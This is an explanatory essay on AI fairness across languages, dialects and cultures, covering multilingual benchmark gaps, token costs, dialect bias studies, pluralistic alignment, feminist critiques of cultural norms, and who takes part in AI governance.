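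|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80 | 93 |
| Manager | 30 | 57 |
| Carpenter | 5 | 14 |

Women's share rises in every job, but nurses are still mostly women and carpenters mostly men. Rozado found a similar pattern in hiring, where women were ahead in almost every job and furthest ahead in the jobs they already dominate.

The results also suggest that overcorrection by human raters is at most part of the explanation. On a logarithmic scale, almost three-quarters of the total increase in the odds had occurred by the end of training on worked examples, before the models saw any preference data. Those examples may themselves have introduced a correction if the people or chatbots that wrote them were trying to avoid stereotypes.

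This is good evidence that post-training can make a model write about more women. It is still conjecture that the same change makes models prefer women's CVs, since writing about a female manager is different from choosing one, or that developers caused this preference by trying to be fair. If they did, a mostly male workforce would have produced systems that favour women. That would contradict the idea that developers simply build in a preference for people like themselves, but support the broader claim that their decisions shape a model's biases.

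## Whether gaps between languages close as models improve

Sceptics predict that as models improve, their performance in languages with little text will catch up with English. This has largely happened on exam questions. The strongest models now do almost as well in Yoruba as in English, though cheaper ones still do noticeably worse. But a model can answer exam questions in Yoruba without knowing much about how Yoruba speakers live, and progress on that kind of knowledge is far less certain.

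### Exam scores in Swahili and Yoruba

The usual test is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. It was written in English and has since been translated into dozens of languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives each Claude model's score in 14 other languages as a percentage of its score in English. An earlier version covers models from 2025. The oldest gives raw scores for models from 2024, which are converted to percentages below. Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-priced line, Haiku is its cheapest, and Fable 5.2 is its strongest public model.

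| Language | Sonnet 3.5 (2024) | Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | Haiku 3.5 (2024) | Haiku 4.5 (2025) | Haiku 5.5 (2026) | Fable 5.2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 96.2 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.7 | 99.6 |
| Hindi | 89.3 | 96.7 | 98.5 | 80.1 | 92.4 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Bengali | 85.9 | 95.4 | 97.2 | 72.9 | 90.4 | 95.4 | 99.2 |
| Swahili | 83.9 | 91.1 | 96.9 | 64.7 | 78.3 | 94.0 | 99.2 |
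| Yoruba | 64.9 | 79.7 | 93.6 | 46.1 | 52.7 | 87.0 | 98.5 |

In two years, Sonnet's shortfall in Yoruba fell from 35 to 6 per cent, and Haiku's from 54 to 13 per cent. Yoruba still comes last for every model. The trend began before these models. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that scores on a Yoruba version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 28.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 51.1 per cent for GPT-4o.

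The percentages for 2024 understate how wide the gap was. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing still scores about 25 per cent. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is:

k + (1 − k)/4

Haiku 3.5 scored 81.5 per cent in English and 37.6 per cent in Yoruba. If a quarter of its guesses were right, it answered about 75 per cent of the English questions and 17 per cent of the Yoruba ones without guessing. Its Yoruba score was almost half its English score, but by this estimate it answered less than a quarter as many questions in Yoruba without guessing.

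When scores are high, a small gap between languages can also mean a large relative difference in error rates. If Haiku 5.5 scores 90 per cent in English, its Yoruba score would be 87 per cent of that, or 78.3 per cent. It would then get 21.7 per cent of the Yoruba questions wrong, more than twice the 10 per cent it would get wrong in English. If Fable 5.2 scores 95 per cent in English, its error rates would be much closer, at 6.4 per cent in Yoruba and 5 per cent in English.

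Some of the improvement comes from how Anthropic ran the tests. It switched to Global-MMLU, a different translated version of MMLU, and ran the newest models at their highest reasoning setting. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows that extra reasoning helps most in the languages where models are weakest. The card covers two models that anyone can download, and its test results include the following, in per cent:

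| Model and reasoning setting | French | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 73.2 | 46.2 | 38.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 80.2 | 60.7 | 50.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 79.6 | 59.9 | 49.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 84.6 | 72.3 | 62.4 |
| o3, high | 90.6 | 86.0 | 78.0 |

For the larger downloadable model, more reasoning raised the French score by 5 points and the Yoruba score by almost 13, but the gap between them was still 22 points. The gap was 30 points for the smaller model and about 13 for o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time. People who can afford only a small model, or who need one that runs on their own computer, therefore benefit least from advances in the strongest models.

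A model that already does very well in English also has little room to improve on MMLU, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent and some of the official answers are wrong. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3 and found that GPT-5 did slightly worse in Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish but marginally better in eight other languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. The gap between languages can narrow because scores in the leading languages have stopped rising on this test, even if the model is still getting better at harder work in English.

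An average over many languages can hide a large gap in one of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an average of 94.0 per cent over 42 languages on Global-MMLU. A model that scored 95 per cent in 41 of them and 53 per cent in the last would have the same average. The *System Card* also says that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. A multiple-choice test would not reveal this, because the model has to read a language such as Yoruba but hardly has to write any.

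### How a skill passes from one language to another

Sceptics attribute these gains to models applying what they learn in English to other languages. A multilingual model can represent the Swahili *tano* and the English *five* in similar ways, and then do the same arithmetic with either. It needs enough Swahili text to connect the words to what it has already learned, but far less than it would need to learn arithmetic from Swahili alone.

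The scores do not show how much of the improvement came from this kind of transfer, because developers may also have added more Yoruba text, and they rarely publish each language's share of their data. According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, the training data included text generated by other models. Once one model can write passable Yoruba, a company can use it to produce Yoruba training data for the next model. The sceptics' prediction concerned groups whose share of the data stays the same, so it cannot be tested on finished commercial models.

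*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) offers cleaner evidence because the researchers controlled the language of the extra training. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on reasoning tasks using group relative policy optimisation, which rewards a model's better answers over its worse ones. When they trained it only in English, its scores on puzzles it had not practised rose by 4.9 percentage points in English, 5.1 in Swahili, 4.5 in Bengali, 2.9 in French and 2.0 in Japanese.

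Swahili gained about as much from English practice as English did, and more than some languages with far more text. But nearly equal gains leave the original gap almost unchanged. If the model had started 20 points lower in Swahili, it would still have been 19.8 points lower afterwards. The puzzles had English content, which may have made it easier for the gains to transfer to other languages.

Training in another language sometimes worked better than training in English. Training in Thai raised the average score across languages by 6.0 points when the reward favoured English, compared with 3.6 points for training in English. When the reward favoured Thai, training in Thai raised the score by only 2.5 points. Training in Spanish helped more when the reward favoured Spanish (4.3 points) than when it favoured English (3.7 points). These results come from one very small model, but they suggest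 that the best training language depends on more than how much text exists in it.

### Where transfer stops

A model asked a question in Swahili can reason in English, and the language it reasons in can greatly affect its accuracy. For *Language Matters* (2025), researchers wrote the opening words of a model's reasoning in either English or the language of the question, so that the model would continue in that language. The table gives some of their MMLU results, in per cent.

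| Model | English question, English reasoning | Swahili question, English reasoning | Swahili question, Swahili reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.7 | 29.8 | 18.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 91.4 | 59.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.4 | 61.1 | 62.2 |

QwQ did no better than guessing when it reasoned in Swahili. Its score on the Swahili questions rose 36 points when it reasoned in English, so it must have understood many of them and had the knowledge to answer them. That score was still almost 32 points below its score on English questions, most likely because it misread some of the Swahili, which better English would not fix.

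Qwen3, a newer model, overcame QwQ's biggest problem, which was reasoning in Swahili. It reasoned about as well in Swahili as in English, but still scored more than 23 points lower on Swahili questions than on English ones. QwQ had no such difficulty with Spanish, scoring 89.1 per cent when it reasoned in English and 89.2 per cent when it reasoned in Spanish. A model seems to need a certain amount of text in a language before it can apply what it has learned from other languages, and this is the strongest point in favour of the missing-data view.

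Another workaround is to translate the question into English before giving it to the model. *IrokoBench* (2024) tested this approach on 14 models in 16 African languages, using questions on mathematics, general knowledge and logical inference that professional translators had prepared in those languages. Performance dropped sharply in the African languages. Translating the questions into English first helped some of the larger models that had learned mainly from English, which again suggests that their difficulty was more with the language than with the tasks.

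Translation works well for a mathematics problem but helps much less when someone asks how to behave at a funeral, because the right answer in English may be wrong for the person asking.

### What a translated exam leaves out

MMLU draws heavily on American exams, so a Yoruba translation still includes questions about American law. Singh and colleagues, who created Global-MMLU in 2024, found that 28 per cent of MMLU questions required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9 per cent concerned North America or Europe. The ranking of models also changed when the researchers looked only at the culturally sensitive questions.

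Fable 5.2's near-perfect relative score in Yoruba therefore shows that it can answer a Western exam almost as well in Yoruba as in English. This is valuable to a Yoruba-speaking medical student. But transfer from English should work best on this kind of test, so the score probably exaggerates how well models serve Yoruba speakers in general.

Tests written locally avoid part of this problem. INCLUDE, for example, takes its questions from academic and professional exams in 44 languages. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported an average of 90.5 per cent on INCLUDE and 93.2 per cent on Global-MMLU. On MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English, the same model scored 92.9 per cent. The tests differ in languages and difficulty, so the gaps between these averages do not measure a loss of cultural knowledge. Still, a score above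 90 per cent on local exams is evidence that strong models' knowledge extends beyond the West.

However, exams cover what schools and professional bodies teach, which leaves out much of a culture. *MSQA* (2026) collected 1,064 short factual questions from original sources in 11 language groups. Researchers from ByteDance and other organisations designed the questions to be hard for models to answer by relying on English. They asked 21 leading models each question five times and found that good performance across languages could hide a substantial drop in cultural knowledge. The drop varied by locality in a way that fits uneven coverage in the training data, though the researchers did not test this by changing that data.

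The models were often confident about cultural questions that they got wrong, so users had no warning. They also gave different answers to the same question on different attempts. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering correctly each time. The chance that at least one of five attempts is right is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Over repeated attempts, the model usually gave the correct answer at least once, so it would score well if any correct attempt counted. But a user who asked only once would usually get a wrong answer. Search cannot find customs that nobody has written about online, and letting the models look up documents helped only a little with obscure cultural facts. It also helped more for some cultures than for others.

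*CultureScope* (2025), which tested models' understanding of Spanish and Chinese culture, found that longer reasoning did not reliably make up for missing cultural knowledge. Performance depended on knowing the culture, not just the language. OpenAI's models, by contrast, made large gains on the Yoruba exam when they reasoned for longer. A model can solve a physics problem using principles it learned in English, but it cannot work out what people in a particular town eat at a wedding. Adding languages to the training data does not necessarily supply such facts, since the share of cultural content in the data soon levels off.

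A model can also answer factual questions about a culture correctly without giving answers that reflect its values. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm et al., 2025) tested whether answers from Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's models came closer to people's values as the models became better at languages. It compared the full spread of the models' answers, not only the average, with the World Values Survey in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese.

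In Portuguese, better models matched people's values more closely. The pattern was inconsistent in the other languages, and the researchers concluded that gains in language ability do not guarantee cultural alignment. Their measure shares the weaknesses of other survey-based tests. All four languages also have plenty of text, so the study cannot show what happens to values when a model learns a language with little text, such as Yoruba. Still, if fluency automatically brought cultural alignment, one would expect to see it in languages like Danish and Dutch.

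### Why some languages cost more

Even when a model answers equally well in two languages, it can cost more to use in one of them. Companies usually bill by the token, and the same meaning often takes more tokens in a language the tokeniser was not designed around. A tokeniser may split a Tamil word, for example, into many pieces, sometimes smaller than a letter.

Suppose that a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, and that the company charges $5 for a million tokens. A business that sends a million such sentences pays:

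English: 1,000,000 × 20 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $100

Other language: 1,000,000 × 60 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $300

The context window, which is the limited number of tokens a model can take in at once, also fills up sooner. A window of 200,000 tokens holds 10,000 of the English sentences but only about 3,300 of the others, so a long document or conversation outgrows it after about a third as many sentences. Replies take longer too, because the model produces them one token at a time.

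These ratios depend on the developer as well as the language. In a recent comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.19 characters of Tamil per token, while Google's Gemini averaged 4.24. A Tamil text of 1,000 characters would come to about 840 tokens for Claude and 236 for Gemini. At the same price per token, it would cost 3.6 times as much to process with Claude.

Developers can greatly reduce the difference in token counts between languages. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it published a sample sentence that had taken 145 tokens in Gujarati and 27 in English with its previous tokeniser, but took 33 and 24 with the new one. The ratio fell from 5.4 to 1.4, although Gujarati itself had not changed and there was still very little of it online. The extra tokens were mostly the result of a design decision, as the decision-maker view would predict, and a company could reverse that decision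 without recruiting any Gujarati raters.

Extra reasoning can improve a model's answers, but it is more expensive in languages that need more tokens for the same content. If a model needs twice as many reasoning steps to answer correctly in a low-resource language, and each step takes three times as many tokens, the reasoning uses six times as many tokens. Reasoning in English avoids the threefold increase, except in the question and the final reply, but users then have to read English to check the reasoning.

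### Safety research in other languages

Exam scores do not measure how safely a model behaves, and safety research has concentrated on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong et al., EMNLP 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024. Even widely spoken languages other than English seldom had studies of their own and usually appeared only in larger multilingual tests. Papers that covered only English often did not say so, which makes it easy to mistake a finding about English for one about the model in general.

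Models' safeguards are generally weaker in low-resource languages. Models that score better on exams would not necessarily have stronger safeguards in these languages, because a model may understand a request in a language in which nobody has checked its behaviour.

Reward models have a related problem. The usual test asks a reward model to pick the better of two answers, so guessing scores 50 per cent, and researchers have found reward models scoring close to this in low-resource languages. If a reward model picks correctly with probability p, it pushes the assistant in the right direction with probability p and in the wrong direction with probability 1 − p. The average push in the right direction is proportional to:

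p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A reward model that is right 90 per cent of the time and wrong 10 per cent of the time gives a net signal of 0.8. At 55 per cent accuracy the signal is 0.1, which is eight times weaker. At 50 per cent it is zero, and more training with that reward model would teach the assistant nothing about what speakers prefer.

An assistant that behaves well in such a language has therefore probably learned most of its good behaviour from ratings in English and other well-resourced languages. The same transfer closes the gap in exams, but on questions of taste or manners it may also carry over the preferences of raters who have never used the language.

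### Prejudice against a dialect

A narrowing gap between languages is also weak evidence of how models treat people who speak a less prestigious form of English. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) examines what models infer about speakers of African American English.

Researchers tested five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, by adapting a method linguists use to study people's attitudes to accents. They gave each model a short text in African American English or Standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked it to describe the writer or make a decision about them. Some of the texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy" and another beginning "I am so happy".

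The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used Standard American English. When asked to sentence defendants who had committed murder to either life imprisonment or death, the models chose death for 27.7 per cent of those who used African American English and 22.8 per cent of those who used Standard American English.

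When Hofmann and colleagues asked models openly about Black people, the newer ones gave much more favourable descriptions. Training on human feedback had reduced the prejudice models expressed when race was named, but not their prejudice about dialect. Larger models understood African American English better but were no less prejudiced against its speakers, which shows that greater capability does not always remove bias by itself.

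The experiment differs from real court decisions, which do not rest on one sentence, and its numbers do not describe current systems because the models it tested are now several generations old. Its design is still useful because an exam could not have detected the problem. A model could answer every MMLU question equally well in both dialects and still recommend a worse job for the person who wrote "I be so happy".

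## Whose norms a model should follow where cultures disagree

Even if a model worked equally well in every language and dialect, its developers would still have to decide how it should answer questions on which societies disagree. This decision is hardest where local norms restrict women, because adapting the model to such a culture may make it worse for many of the women in it.

Suppose a married woman of 24 is offered a job at a bank in the next town. Her husband and his parents want her to turn it down, and wives in her society usually defer to their husbands' families. She asks a chatbot what to do. Chatbots' default advice in such dilemmas leans towards personal choice, but this does not settle what they should advise. Developers could have the model follow the norms of her society, respect the same human rights everywhere, or present several reasonable views and let her choose. They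 could also use a fair procedure to decide how the model should respond.

### Following the user's society

A model that follows local norms would tell her that people around her expect a wife to respect the family's wishes. It might help her decline the offer politely or look for work that her in-laws would accept. The best argument for this policy is that she, not the chatbot's developers, has to live with the consequences of a quarrel. A company in California also has no obvious right to reform marriage in other countries.

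Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives this argument a political basis. People in a society can agree on principles of justice while holding different religious and moral beliefs, and an AI system that follows those principles does not impose an outsider's values on them. Non-liberal societies can reach such agreements too. But Gabriel thinks the policy has limits. Some practices with wide local support are oppressive, and governing a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. AI may also be as hard to divide into national versions as the internet.

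A society's overall view can differ from the view of its women. Suppose that 80 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women think a wife should refuse a job that her husband's family opposes. If there are as many women as men, overall support is:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

A model that gives the majority's answer would tell her to refuse, although most women in her society disagree.

Reproducing the full range of opinion would not help her much either. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model "distributionally pluralistic" if it gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. Of the women who asked, such a model would tell 60 per cent to refuse the job and 40 per cent to take it, more or less at random. That is useful for simulating an opinion poll, the kind of use Sorensen and colleagues have in mind, but it makes the personal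 advice each woman gets a matter of chance.

### Who speaks for a culture

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin described the underlying conflict in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), arguing that granting special rights to cultural groups can conflict with equality for women. In a 2001 talk with the same title, she insisted that anyone who claims rights for a group should consult its women, not only its elders or men.

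One of Okin's examples was a 73-year-old Muslim woman in India whose husband, a successful lawyer, had divorced her after 40 years and left her without an income. The Supreme Court ordered him to support her. Many Muslims objected that the Hindu majority had no right to enforce their marriage law, and in 1986 the government passed an act that, in Okin's account, overturned the judgment. A model that treated the act as the Muslim view of divorce would leave out the view of the Muslim woman who had gone to court.

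Okin also borrowed the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people who can leave a relationship more easily have more say within it. A salary from the bank job would strengthen the woman's position at home even if she never wanted to leave. If she followed advice to turn the job down, she would have less say in every later disagreement.

Okin observed that governments accept culture as an excuse for treating women unequally more readily than for racial discrimination or whaling. Developers could check their own policy for the same double standard. If they would let a model endorse a local norm that keeps wives out of banks, but not one that keeps out an ethnic minority, they need a reason for the difference.

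Okin's critics accepted part of this. In *Varied Moral World*, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh agreed that forced marriage and similar practices are evil, but argued that outsiders should demand respect for certain basic rights and "go no further". Some women do not share the feminist view of their situation, and Parekh thought it patronising to call them indoctrinated. For instance, some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands wore headscarves partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Parekh also warned that a community under constant outside pressure may unite and resist reform.

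The cultural theorist Homi Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, accused Okin of treating minority cultures as monolithic and Western liberalism as the standard for judging them. That approach overlooked feminists in Asia and the Middle East, who had been campaigning for women's rights since the 1920s.

In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin denied wanting to eliminate any culture and repeated that women should be heard separately. She thought it especially important to hear from young women, because they often have the most at stake and disagree with one another. Older women may have gained their status by upholding their culture's rules.

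In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, Kukathas (2001) agreed with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism are in tension. According to Parekh, Kukathas would let minority communities preserve their cultures as long as dissenters are free to leave. But a woman with no income would find it hard to leave.

Okin's argument gives developers a reason not to assume that a woman shares her family's view, and Parekh's gives them a reason not to assume that she secretly wants to defy her family. A chatbot can avoid both assumptions by asking her what she wants. A national average cannot reveal this, and she probably already knows what her neighbours think.

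### A floor of human rights

Developers could instead let a model adapt to local customs as long as it respects a minimum set by human rights. The model would tell the woman that the decision is hers, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the right to free choice of employment. It could still help her keep the peace with her in-laws. It would refuse to help her husband lock her in or hide her identity papers.

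Gabriel argues that people could agree on such a floor without accepting one moral theory, because they can support the same rights for different reasons. Some believe human life is sacred, while others see rights as a contract between citizens and the state or as a proven way to reduce harm. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for its models, calls human safety and human rights "paramount". OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* applies the same principles to versions adapted for particular countries. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues urge Anthropic to use human rights law to define the ethical terms in its rules.

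A floor of basic rights establishes that the woman may take the job, but not whether she should. Gabriel describes a trade-off in which rights against being harmed have wide support but settle few questions, while rights to goods and services would guide a model more fully but have much less support.

The minimum standard set by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also has gaps where women need it most. Okin argued that the Declaration, adopted in 1948, reads as though it was written about men, with women added afterwards. It protects people mainly against their governments, but the person who attacks or confines a woman is often her husband, boyfriend or father. It also protects family privacy and honour, which some families have used to justify punishing daughters.

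A later treaty, the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women, deals with marriage directly. Article 16 gives husbands and wives the same rights, including the right to choose an occupation. But Okin named India, Bangladesh, Iraq, Jordan, Morocco and Israel among the countries that had expressed reservations about the article. Most objections to the treaty were on cultural or religious grounds. Several governments have therefore not fully accepted the article containing the right that matters most to the woman with the job offer.

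Some would object that "human rights" is a neutral-sounding name for Western values. Gabriel found reason for concern in a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents. The review reported global convergence on principles such as fairness and transparency, but companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. People who agree on the word "fairness" may also mean different things by it.

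This is a good objection to letting AI companies decide what the floor includes, but a weaker one to including women's rights. The governments that reject equality in marriage do not speak for everyone they govern. Bhabha's point about Asian and Middle Eastern feminists also counts against treating women's equality as a Western import. Those feminists would be obvious people to consult about the floor.

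### Several views, or the user's own choice

Sorensen and colleagues propose two other kinds of pluralism that leave more of the decision to the user. An "Overton-pluralistic" model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable. A "steerably pluralistic" model answers faithfully from whichever perspective it is given.

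In the first case, the chatbot would lay out the arguments for refusing, accepting, and proposing a six-month trial, with the likely drawbacks of each. In the second, the woman could ask for the advice of a religious scholar or a career mentor. Both appeal because they treat her as able to make up her own mind. They also relieve companies of a role they may not want. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* warns that if its models obeyed only instructions they judged good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

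Post-training seems to have made models' answers less varied. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of models' and people's survey answers, where zero means identical. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance rose after post-training from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese respondents and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Americans. The post-trained models concentrated on fewer answers, though such a model may still list several when asked. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to list several answers. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to combine their answers.

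Somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population and setting a minimum level of support. Suppose that women under 25 make up 8 per cent of adults, that 60 per cent of them think a wife may take a job without her family's consent, and that nobody else does. Support in the whole population is:

0.08 × 60% = 4.8%

With a threshold of 5 per cent, the model would never mention the view that most young women hold. A lower threshold would include that view, but might also include the view that a husband may lock his wife in. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to exclude unsafe answers, so presenting several views still depends on something like a minimum standard.

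Her in-laws could object that a model takes sides when it lists disobedience as reasonable, and a feminist could object to it listing obedience. Sorensen and colleagues themselves warn of false balance, where a model presents a fringe opinion as equal to a well-supported one. Stating how much support each answer has would help, but they note that models struggle to do this accurately.

Letting users choose a perspective creates another problem in places where women often borrow phones. If a woman borrows her husband's phone and he has set his chatbot to give traditional advice, she will get that advice too.

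### When adapting to a group becomes stereotyping

A model can also guess the user's perspective from her group. Ziems and colleagues list adapting models to cultures as a popular use of steering, and developers often do this by naming a group in the prompt. Evidence from September 2026 suggests that naming a group can make a model's answers less like those of the people it is meant to represent.

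Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (*LLM-as-a-Demographic*, 2026) tested 23 downloadable models on texts that 971 people had rated for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. They asked the models to rate the texts, first with no group mentioned and then as a member of a particular group, such as a woman or a Black person. They compared the spread of the models' ratings with the spread of the group's ratings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

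Without a profile, the models generally matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a profile to post-trained models improved the match for White people and men but worsened it for Black people, Asian people and women. The largest loss was for Black women on offensiveness, at 0.087. Since the ratings had five points, and therefore four steps between the lowest and the highest, the models' ratings moved further from Black women's by:

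0.087 × 4 ≈ 0.35 of a step

The next table shows why this happened. It gives the average difference between each group's offensiveness ratings and those of all raters, and how much naming the group changed the post-trained models' ratings. Both use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Actual difference | Change when the prompt named the group |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White people | −0.018 | −0.026 |
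| Asian people | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women and men found the texts almost equally offensive, but the models rated them as more offensive when told to answer as a woman. The models also exaggerated the real difference in Black people's ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that giving a model a demographic profile moves it towards a stereotype of the group.

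Pretrained models did not show this split, since a profile improved the match for every group, so post-training may be the source of the problem. In the post-trained models, a profile also worsened the match for people with graduate degrees and improved it for people with only a high-school education, so the harm does not consistently fall on disadvantaged groups. The texts were all in English, each had only about six ratings, and none of the tasks involved advice. Naming a country, by contrast, usually brings a model's survey answers closer to those of people there.

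Still, the study is a good reason for a chatbot not to infer what the woman wants from her sex and nationality. Occhipinti and colleagues cite research in which people's past judgements predicted their ratings better than demographic labels did. The chatbot would probably learn more by asking her a few questions about her marriage, money and ambitions.

### Settling the matter by a fair procedure

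Gabriel doubts that people will ever agree on one set of values, even if somebody discovers the right one, because evidence and argument would not persuade everyone. The task is therefore to find a fair way to choose principles. The woman's answer would depend on which principles were chosen, and people who disliked them would at least have taken part in choosing them.

One procedure is a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. People choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, to benefit the worst-off. Someone who might turn out to be the wife, the husband or the mother-in-law would probably reject a rule of always telling wives to obey, and might also reject one that ignored family ties. A religious traditionalist could object that people who have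 forgotten their faith cannot judge what it requires.

Real people could vote instead, which would give the result more legitimacy. But majority preferences can form a cycle, so that whichever option wins, most voters would prefer a different one. Suppose the options are to advise refusing the job, to advise taking it, or to present both sides. A third of voters rank them refuse, both, take. Another third rank them both, take, refuse, and the rest rank them take, refuse, both. Two-thirds then prefer "refuse" to "both", two-thirds prefer "both" to "take", and two-thirds prefer "take" to "refuse".

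Sorensen and colleagues suggest having a "jury" score each reply and combining the scores with a formula:

w = [(1/n) × Σ jᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of jurors and jᵢ is juror i's score. α sets how much weight the least satisfied jurors get. At α = 0, w is the ordinary average. At α = 1, where this formula is undefined, w is the geometric mean instead. As α grows without limit, w approaches the lowest score.

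Suppose ten jurors score two replies to a woman on a scale of 1 to 10. Eight give "respect your family's wishes" an 8, and the other two, both young women, give it a 1. All ten give a 6 to the reply that sets out her options.

| Rule for combining scores | "Respect your family's wishes" | Setting out her options |
|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 5.3 | 6.0 |
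| Lowest score (α → ∞) | 1.0 | 6.0 |

The average favours telling her to obey, while the other two rules favour setting out her options. Choosing α is therefore itself a moral decision. Sorensen and colleagues warn that some rules allow a majority to tyrannise a minority, while averaging can give too much influence to fanatics who give extreme scores. It is also unclear whether one person's score of 6 means the same as another's.

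A fair procedure can also produce an unjust result. Gabriel points out that past societies widely accepted serious injustices and advises against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

### What raters are for

Developers already use a kind of panel when people rate models' answers in post-training. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely make clear what these raters are for, and distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide, as a sort of "mini-legislature" for the public. The role determines who should do the rating.

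| Role | Who should rate | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would | Mostly error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Often error |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Real differences of opinion |
| Authority | A randomly chosen, representative group | A dispute to settle by a fair rule |

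OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly because they agreed with its researchers, so the raters were stand-ins for the model's designers. Coyne argues that complaints about unrepresentative raters are misplaced when the raters are only there to copy the designers. Critics would instead have to challenge the designers' right to decide which norms the model follows.

When raters are used to learn what a community thinks, women should make up about the same share of raters as of the community. To learn what causes harm, it matters more that raters have varied experiences than that they match the population. For example, a few women who have taken jobs against their families' wishes may know of dangers that a large representative sample would miss.

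A representative panel has authority only if the designers accept decisions they disagree with. A company that advertises its raters as representatives of the public but removes those who disagree with its staff can appear to share responsibility for the results while keeping control of them. The same condition applies when companies invite public input into their models' rules.

Coyne recommends separating the questions that raters answer and choosing the raters' role in each. For the woman's question, people who know local employment law could check the facts, and a representative sample could predict how her neighbours would react. The company could choose the tone itself. Reasonable people persistently disagree about whether the chatbot should recommend an answer or only set out her options, so a panel with authority could decide that. But a panel drawn from her country, one drawn from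 the model's users worldwide and one made up of women like her might reach different decisions, and the designers would still have to choose which to convene.

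## Who is absent from AI governance, and whether inclusion changes systems

Most countries had no part in the first agreements between governments on how to handle AI. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) examines seven initiatives outside the UN, including the 2019 principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Seven countries had joined all seven, while 118, or 61 per cent of the UN's members, had joined none.

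| UN regional group | Members | Members in none of the seven initiatives | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0 |

One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only the seven G7 members could have joined them all. Leaving that statement out would not change the figure of 118, because the G7 countries had all joined other initiatives. But the advisory body excluded texts adopted within the UN, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which reached far more countries.

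Participation has widened since 2024. In February 2026, India hosted the fourth global AI summit, the first in the Global South, which produced the non-binding New Delhi Declaration. Reports differ on how many countries and international organisations endorsed it. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) gives 88, *The Big Picture* (The Asia Group, 2026) gives 89, and *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (CADE) gives 91. Even if all 91 were countries, about 100 UN members did not sign. The totals also do not show how many of the 118 countries in the 2024 count signed, so they are not an update to that count.

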